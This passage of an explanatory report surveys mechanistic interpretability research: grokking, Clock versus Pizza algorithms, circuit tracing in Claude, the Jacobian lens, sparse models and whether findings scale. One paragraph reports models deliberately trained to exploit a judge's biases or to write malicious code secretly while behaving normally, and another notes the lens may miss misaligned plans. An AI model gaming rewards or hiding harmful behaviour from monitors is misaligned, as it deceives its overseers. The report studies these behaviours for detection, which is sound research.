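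Ablations supported the same account. Removing any one of the five circles from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the parts that the account leaves out were apparently doing slight harm. When the team removed from the perceptron's activations the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73).

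Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could show that the network's sudden improvement on new sums was the last stage of a gradual change that the accuracy curve had hidden. They measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five circles and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and made no use of the circles. The circles then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, although performance on new sums stayed flat. Performance on new sums jumped only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

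These measurements depend on knowing which circles the finished network uses, so researchers can't use them to predict when the jump will happen. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues write that researchers would need to automate it for larger models.

### The same task, a different algorithm

Ziming Liu, who argues that AI is simpler to study than physics, helped show that this result doesn't automatically carry over even to similar networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer networks to add the numbers 0 to 58. One was a standard transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it treated every pair of numbers the same way. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but they used different algorithms to add them. The standard transformer used the one that Nanda and colleagues had found, which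 Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with fixed attention used one they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15° from the centre. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint is at 195°, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line, and each sum has its own line. The network can therefore get the sum from the line the midpoint is on, much like telling which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

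The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre. Pairs that are nearly opposite have midpoints close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. This weakness appears in the formulas for the scores, where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

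Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite positions. To check this, Zhong and colleagues tested the networks with only one circle at a time. The accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the standard transformer showed no such pattern. The full fixed-attention network compensates by using several circles that fail at different values of this difference. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

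The team also fitted both formulas to the scores of the network with fixed attention. On each of the network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who hadn't thought of the Pizza algorithm might have seen the circles and the 75% fit, attributed the rest to noise, and wrongly concluded that the network used the Clock algorithm.

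Small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can change which algorithm it learns. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used non-circular arrangements. *The Clock and the Pizza* therefore recommends mapping which settings lead to which algorithm instead of studying single networks. The algorithms may also be versions of a more general procedure, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for.

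### Tracing a computation through Claude

Nobody could write a formula by hand for each unit of a large language model, and because of superposition many units have no single meaning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic uses instead. Its central tool is a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses a few active features to approximate what a perceptron does to its input. The Anthropic team used a version in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. They trained it with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

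Replacing the small model's perceptrons with the transcoder gives a new model built from features that people can try to label. Its most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the cases tested. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Half is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a separate version of the replacement for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and add a correction wherever the transcoder is inaccurate, so that the output exactly matches the original's. With the attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features. If an earlier feature has an activation of 2 and connects to a later one with a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. The researchers draw these contributions as a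 graph running from the prompt to the answer, then remove the less important parts. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several paths working in parallel. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits and contains a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Together, these paths give 95.

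To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of chosen features in the real model. The results support separate paths for size and last digit, but not a simple rule for how the last digit changes. When the features for "ends in 6" were reversed, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and seems to get its last digit from adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to take this explanation of the last digit too seriously.

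Many prompts give less insight than this one. According to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party collection of notes on AI research, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight.

The largest gap is attention, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. In another, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns by pairs of features.

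The corrections cause a different problem, since the graph doesn't show what produces them and no one can interpret them. When the team gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, the graph for that part of the prompt consisted almost entirely of corrections, so they couldn't trace why Haiku refused. The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

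Researchers outside Anthropic can apply the method to open models. Neuronpedia reports that a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode has replicated and extended it.

### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different method, which looks for concepts that a model could put into words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Each layer of a model passes a list of numbers to the next. The researchers calculate how a small change to that list in a middle layer would affect what the model says at that point or later, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. A change might make "spider" more likely in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt, so they use the average to find the direction that makes "spider" more likely in general. Every token in the model's vocabulary gets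 such a direction at every layer. The team calls the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of such effects.

They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without mentioning a spider, but the lens shows "spider" prominently in the middle layers. The team then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, and the model's answer became 6. For example, if the activations contain 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap makes these 0.2 and 3 and changes nothing else.

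Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Another experiment tested whether the same swap worked for several different questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across 16 types of question, and in 101 when their strength was doubled.

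The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model first infers the animal and then the number of legs.

Another objection is that almost any direction related to spiders might have the same effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's representation without using the lens. They split it into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part separately:

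| | Naming an item the model was told to think of | Answering a question with an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation made from lens directions | 6–7% | About 10–15% |
| Swap of that part succeeds | 59% | 61% |
| Swap of the remainder succeeds | 5% | 28% |
| Swap of the remainder succeeds when the lens directions are held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the first column, success means that the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the second, that the new answer was the most likely. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the lens directions in later layers. These results are much stronger evidence than the spider example alone, because they compare the proposed explanation with an alternative that could well have done better.

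The team also looked for tasks that don't depend on these directions. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage, it labeled the passage as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still produced fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, but hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text is positive.

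Anthropic's plain-language summary makes the stronger claim that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The measurements don't quite show that, because the model could still reason in writing. It did much better on school mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which fits the explanation that it uses these directions to hold intermediate results.

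The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcomed the findings. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the swaps "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also objected that the first draft had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace seen in experiments on people. Gurnee and colleagues then added a test with blends of two country names. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

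Claude is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. But the method needs only a model's weights and some text, so they can try it on open-weight models. In the commentary, Neel Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on one such model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another.

The lens lists active words but doesn't show how they relate to one another, and it works poorly for concepts that can't be named with a single token. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists or predict which tasks will depend on these directions. A misaligned habit that training had made automatic might not show up in the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the lens would be enough to catch dangerous plans. The experiments show that "spider" affects the answer, but not how later layers get from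 "spider" to 8.

### Training networks to be easier to read

All of this work tries to understand networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to train language models that are easier to understand, by forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In an ordinary network with layers of 1,000 units, each unit receives input from 1,000 others. If only one weight in a hundred were nonzero, each would receive input from about ten, few enough for a person to check them all.

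The team then removed as much of each model as they could without losing a given simple skill. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. The team also did the opposite, removing only the circuit, and performance on the skill fell severely. A circuit that passes both tests is enough for the skill and is the part that the intact model uses.

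These results suggest that at least some of the tangle in ordinary networks comes from how people train them, and that simple skills don't require it, though complicated skills might. An explanation of a sparse model also may not apply to the ordinary model that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with simple translations between their activations. A computation could then pass from one model to the other and back and still predict text well.

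A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model from the Pythia suite. However, a single weight can be part of many circuits and do something different in each.

### How a false explanation can look right

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, which can easily lead to mistakes. A feature that is active on "36 + 59 =" and similar sums might represent an answer ending in 5 or last digits of 6 and 9, and in ordinary text a 5 comes next in either case. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake, and noticed only because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100. They ask how much worse the errors must be for features related to refusing a request,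 where nobody can list all the cases.

Checking labels automatically doesn't solve the problem. In the usual procedure, one language model writes a label from examples, and researchers score the label by how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active in other texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to untrained transformers with random weights. The features scored similarly to those from trained models.

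One likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still produces different activations for "dog" than for other words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on "dog", and the label "the word dog" will get an excellent score. The label may be correct, but it describes the input, not anything the network has learned. Some features found in a trained model may still reflect what it learned, but Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high score alone can't establish this. Researchers therefore need to run the same analysis on a random network and report the difference.

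Another way to test explanations is to see whether they help with practical tasks. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith et al., March 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe trained directly on the activations as ways to detect harmful requests. The probe did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data, where one might have hoped that meaningful features would help. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

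Other comparisons from early 2025 had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the features gave no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that asking for a concept in the prompt steered a model towards it better than changing the model's activations did. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts.

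Defenders can reply that these are the wrong tasks, because researchers who already know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples don't need a tool for discovering concepts. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoder features got better interpretability scores than the model's own neurons, counting only strongly active neurons, and accounted for more of the model's computation. But a random network also gets good interpretability scores, and features can account for a model's activations without using the same mechanism as the model. Researchers who claim to have discovered an unknown concept therefore need other evidence for it, such as a successful intervention.

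Interventions need controls too. Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output, so an effect means little until researchers compare it with that of an equally large change in a random direction. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they studied how removing lens directions changed the way models describe experiences. Testing on only a few examples also leaves the success rate uncertain. If an intervention worked on all of eight passages, its true success rate could still be as low as about 68%, by a standard 95% confidence interval. The certified claims that He and colleagues made about attention heads guard against this problem.

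### Tests with a known answer

It is easiest to catch a method giving a wrong answer when the right one is already known. Engineers had the design of the 6502 chip, and researchers can get a similar check for neural networks by starting with an explanation and building a network to match it. The exclusive-or network is a tiny example, because someone chose its weights to perform a known task.

Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind made this practical for transformers in 2023 with Tracr, a compiler. It translates a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer that carries out the same steps. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method could pass a test on them by exploiting the tidiness and then fail on a real model. In *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks with gradient descent while forcing them to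 follow a chosen circuit. These networks look more like ordinary ones, and the correct circuit is still known.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB (Mueller et al., 2025), combines several such tests. One part scores methods on how well they find the components and connections behind a skill, and includes a network with a known circuit. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. The other part scores methods on how well they locate an intermediate quantity, such as whether an addition needs a carry. Methods that receive the quantity's correct values during training did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's own neurons.

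Current methods can therefore find many of the important parts of a circuit when the skill is well defined. They are less able to find an unknown variable without help, which a researcher would need to do in a model that nobody understands. MIB also uses ordinary language models, whose true mechanisms are unknown, so for those it can score how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour but cannot check whether the circuit is the right one.

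Researchers can also hide something in a model and check whether a tool reveals it. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic judge, and "reward" and "bias" appeared among the active words. In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick", even on prompts where its visible behaviour was normal. The results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had hidden. In a real audit, nobody would know which words to look for or whether there was anything to find.

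### Predictions that could fail

When nobody knows a model's mechanism, the best test of an explanation is whether it predicts something that wasn't used to find it. The Pizza algorithm passed such a test. Its formula implies that a network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers, and the network did. Zhong and colleagues could also check their account on every possible sum. Nobody can check every possible input to a language model, so the equivalent test is to work out an explanation on one set of prompts, write down what it predicts for another set, and only then run the model on the second set.

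Researchers should also fix their predictions about interventions in advance. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried an intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which gives an explanation several chances to succeed. With 17 independent attempts and a 5% chance of a false success in each, the chance of at least one is 58%. Results for neighbouring layers aren't independent, so the real risk is smaller, but a reader can't tell how much smaller. Ameisen and colleagues also checked mainly whether other features rose or fell, not by how much, and they acknowledge that their graphs imply much finer predictions than these experiments can test.

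Researchers can also use an explanation to predict the result of a new kind of experiment. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model uses the same directions for silent reasoning as for speech, changing what it would say should change how it acts. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, without training it to behave differently. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Ethics-related words also appeared in the lens, as predicted. On a test of deception, however, removing the directions for those words reversed only part of the improvement, so the explanation was incomplete.

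Ameisen and colleagues set the most demanding standard for their own work, which is that researchers should ideally be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature. They tested their method against this standard by making the same changes in the real model and in its replacement. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The errors grew from layer to layer, and many layers later the predicted size of the effect could be completely wrong.

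## Do findings in small networks hold in large ones?

Researchers' most complete explanations are of networks that add numbers below 113. The models people use are many thousands of times larger. Advocates of scaling, who think AI improves mainly through larger models and more training data, object that small networks may be the wrong ones to study. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, and a mechanism that explains a small model may play no part in a large one. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) says it "remains uncertain" whether techniques developed on smaller models will transfer to the most advanced ones.

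### Liu's three cases

In *What's the difference*, Liu replies to critics in the scaling camp, who rely on the idea of emergence. The idea comes from natural science, where knowing the parts has often not been enough to explain the whole. Liu rejects the analogy, arguing that a network is a closed system, but a closed system may still have no explanation short enough to use.

His more practical reply is that what happens to a phenomenon as models grow is an empirical question, with three usual outcomes. In his terms, the phenomenon may undergo expansion (become more pronounced), shrinkage (fade), or transformation (turn into a different phenomenon). He thinks the critics consider only shrinkage, while he is betting on the other two. He writes that he would side more firmly with the scaling camp if everything turned out to be shrinkage.

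That concession makes the bet testable, but almost any difference between a small model and a large one could be called a transformation after the fact. To show that one phenomenon has turned into another, researchers need to predict the change in advance or follow it step by step. Liu gives no examples of the three cases, but other researchers' experiments provide a clear example of expansion, a fairly clear one of shrinkage, and something close to a transformation.

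### Heads that look back one token

An example of expansion is the previous-token head, an attention head that looks mainly at the token just before the current one. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured these heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He tested nine versions of each size, trained from different random seeds, at 16 points in training, using ten English stories. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the preceding token, averaged across positions.

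In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the models' highest scores. In the larger models, these heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. Their positions were much less regular, and they might be in different layers in different copies.

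Trott ran the whole study on a laptop, which supports Liu's claim that informative experiments can be run with little compute. But the largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and all of them were trained on the same data. Trott also points out that the scores measure which tokens an attention head attends to, which is not enough to establish what the head does.

### Induction heads in larger models

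Previous-token heads matter partly because induction heads depend on them. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head records that the preceding word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head uses that record to locate "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the main mechanism of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The evidence for small models made only of attention layers included ablations and reverse-engineering, but the evidence for large models with multilayer perceptrons was mainly correlational, and the paper warned that other causes might explain the correlations.

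Later work found that the conclusion did not hold in larger models, at least for one important kind of in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activations represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", the activation of such a head represents something like "give the opposite". To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer make sense. They then replace one head's activation with its average from normal prompts for the task and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

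The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt gave ten examples of a task and then a question. Ablating the top induction heads reduced accuracy, as earlier studies had found. But heads that score highly as induction heads also tend to score fairly highly as function vector heads, so the ablation might have removed some of both. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated it while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely, and the difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head were about equally important.

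The effect of induction heads shrank in larger models, but size is not the main reason the earlier claim failed. The 2022 work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, while the later study measured accuracy on tasks with examples. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the 2022 measure more than function vector heads did, although this difference also narrowed with size. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important source of disagreement. Under the original measure, the shrinkage would have looked much milder.

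Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads and changed during training, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism that later replaces it. The evidence for this change is good because they followed individual heads through training. It resembles a transformation in Liu's sense, but it happened within single models over time rather than between small models and large ones. No transformation between small and large models is as well documented.

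### Does a circuit survive more training and more parameters?

An induction head is one part of a circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked whether whole circuits persist across training and model size. They found circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. The task they studied most closely was completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Mary".

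Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use that information to steer the name-mover heads' attention away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. To test whether each step was still present, Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of ablating the heads responsible for it and divided that by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the same point. If the first ablation lowered the model's preference for "Mary" by 3 units and the second lowered it by 4, the score would be 75%.

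Once the circuit had formed, these scores stayed fairly steady, generally above 50% and above 70% for the final step, but the roles of individual heads changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model could still do the task because other heads took over. If a researcher had identified that head at 20 billion tokens, their description of the algorithm would have remained correct even after the head's role changed.

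The same steps appeared in the larger models, with some differences. The 160-million-parameter model had no heads specialised in detecting repeated names and relied on induction heads instead, while the larger models used both. Heads that suppress repeated words helped the Pythia models reach the correct answer, but worked against it in the original GPT-2 circuit. Larger models tended to use more components for the same task, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. The algorithm found in a small model may therefore also describe a larger one, but confirming this may take much more work.

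These tasks were easy enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends. They also studied a limited range of model sizes. The largest K2-Horizon model has over 130 times as many parameters as the largest model in which they looked for circuits.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) raise a different problem, that a circuit can recur without being specific to its task. They studied six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using the same kind of automated search as Tigges and colleagues. When they built circuits from attention heads and whole perceptrons, most components recurred across examples of the same task. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of the other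 tasks. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same perceptrons, which the models seem to need for almost everything.

The circuit found also depended heavily on the search method. The team measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. Two search methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of these methods applied to two different tasks gave circuits with an overlap of 0.56.

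If researchers find similar circuits in a small model and a large one, they may have found only the general-purpose parts that every model has, or an artifact of their search method. This objection applies less to the study of names, which tested what each kind of head does and how the heads influence one another. For tasks where researchers have compared only lists of components, the evidence that circuits persist in larger models is much weaker.

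Li and Subramani also built circuits at a finer level of detail, from individual neurons. These circuits were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of only about 4% of each example's circuit. The neurons involved vary so much between two sums in the same model that there is little reason to expect a list of them to help with another model.

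### Do different models come to represent things alike?

If all capable models formed similar internal representations, it would matter less which one researchers studied. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are becoming more alike in this way. As vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which things are similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. For example, a vision model might give photographs of a cat and a dog similar activations, and a language model might do the same for their captions. The paper suggests that both kinds of model are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

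Testing this requires comparing lists of activations that have different lengths and no units in common. Researchers give both models matching inputs, such as images and their captions, and compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. A standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares one table from each model that records how similar every input is to every other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width. Long lists of random numbers are nearly at right angles to one another, so all the inputs look about equally different in both models, and the two tables match. For n inputs, if each model assigns every input d independent random numbers, the simplest version of CKA gives a score of about

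d/(n + d)

If activations were random, two unrelated networks of width 1,024 would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs, and two of width 4,096 would score about 0.8. Real activations are less random, so the inflation is usually smaller.

Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Suppose each unrelated pair of layers has a 1% chance of a high score. Two models with two layers each have 4 pairs, so the chance of at least one high score is about 4%. With 12 layers each, there are 144 pairs, and the chance would be 76% if the pairs were independent.

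To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that images no longer matched their captions, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance alone produces. They then rescaled the real score s using a threshold τ that only about 5% of chance results exceed:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

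Scores below the threshold count as zero. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, with 1,024 matched images and texts. For each measure, they calculated how closely the score followed the language models' ability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
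| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one set of points to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which ten inputs are closest to each input | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour measure hardly changed because chance has little effect on it. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their nearest neighbours (10 in 1,023) by chance, whatever their width. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that models converge on the distances between inputs, but they conclude that models do converge on which inputs are neighbours. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

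Two later papers refine the result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points using the shortest total length of line. Larger models agreed more on these connections, which extend across the whole set of inputs, so the convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods. But the convergence weakened as the test required closer agreement on the lengths of the connections. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour measure ignores distances, whereas the original theory, in its idealised form, implies that distances should agree.

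Even if the strong version of the hypothesis were true, models could still use different mechanisms. The Clock and Pizza networks both placed numbers on circles but added them differently. If two models represent the same inputs as similar, it is more reasonable to look for a feature known from one in the other, but researchers still have to check how the second model uses it.

### Small networks as rough versions of infinite ones

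The Discretization Hypothesis says that practical networks approximate infinite ones. This gives theorists a different reason to expect small networks to resemble large ones, although Simon and colleagues note that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. On this view, a network's units and layers are like rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. The area under y = x² between 0 and 1 is exactly one third. Ten rectangles, each as tall as the curve at its right-hand edge, give 0.385, and a hundred give 0.338. The rectangles' jagged tops come from the approximation and matter less as the number of rectangles grows.

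If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain Liu's first two cases. A phenomenon that grows with size may be a property of the infinite network, while one that shrinks may be an effect of the approximation. The hypothesis also allows for abilities that only large models have, just as a coarse weather model contains no thunderstorms. But we can't tell from it how large a network must be for the approximation to be good enough for a particular question.

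Researchers who study infinitely large networks also have to choose whether the dataset grows with the network. Simon and colleagues note that if the dataset stays fixed, an infinitely large network can fit it perfectly, and the scaling laws across model sizes that real models follow disappear. To explain those laws, researchers may have to increase the model and the data together, in a fixed ratio. In that case, a small network is a fair stand-in for a large one only if its dataset is shrunk in the same proportion. Researchers have successfully reused learning rates across widths, which is evidence that this kind of approximation can work when the settings are scaled correctly.

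The hypothesis implies that finite size saves data, time, memory and computation but generally makes a network perform worse. Only a benefit unique to finite size would refute it. It would not be enough to show that narrow networks do better on new data than wide ones, because adding weight decay or stopping training earlier might give the wide networks the same advantage. The hypothesis is refutable in principle, but ruling out every alternative would be difficult, so it would probably survive most single experiments.

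### A new leader every seven weeks

The leading model also changes often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's count of how long each language model led Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times during a year-long study.

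When a new model takes the lead, it may still use the same mechanisms as the old one, since the two may have much the same design and learn from much of the same text. Outsiders can't find out how much the leading models' mechanisms differ, because most of these models are closed. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the leading models differ enough in training data and architecture that researchers should analyse each one individually instead of looking for universal mechanisms.

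Whether this is right depends on what researchers expect to carry over. Trott distinguishes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond, and the evidence for each is different:

| What might match | Evidence from attention heads |
|---|---|
| Function: the part does the same job | Induction heads occur in models of many sizes |
| Development: it appears at the same stage of training | Previous-token heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in all four Pythia sizes tested |
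| Position: it is in the same place | Previous-token heads vary considerably; induction heads tend to be at similar relative depths |
| Relations: it works with the same other parts | Induction heads work with previous-token heads |
| Configuration: its weights or activations have the same geometry | Trott's experiment does not test this |

He suggests that induction heads recur because their function is closely tied to the training task. Repeated sequences are common in text, and detecting them helps any network that predicts the next token. By the same reasoning, findings about what the task and data require should last longer than findings about how one set of weights meets those requirements. Yin and Steinhardt's results show, however, that a part can keep its function but lose much of its importance.

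Findings about particular weights are the least likely to carry over to other networks. Researchers can't use the pair of heads that was sufficient in one copy of GPT-2 small to predict which heads matter in a copy trained from another seed. They also generally have to train and label a new sparse autoencoder for each model. Regularities in training, such as the edge of stability, are more likely to carry over because researchers have found them in several architectures. Networks with different designs can also behave alike. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

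In *Physics of AI*, Liu recommends finding out what a phenomenon depends on by changing the random seed, the model and the data and seeing whether it persists. Few of the studies of language models described here change all three. Trott varied the seed and the size, and Tigges and colleagues varied the size and the amount of training, but both studies kept the data the same. Yin and Steinhardt compared three model families, but families differ in both design and data, so a difference between two of them wouldn't show which was responsible. Fully open models make the missing experiments possible, at least at small sizes.

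Findings that apply to only one model can still be valuable, for example when checking that model for faults before its release. But researchers then have to finish the analysis while the model is still in use, and may have to start again when a new model replaces it.

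## Do publishing and peer review slow the study of networks?

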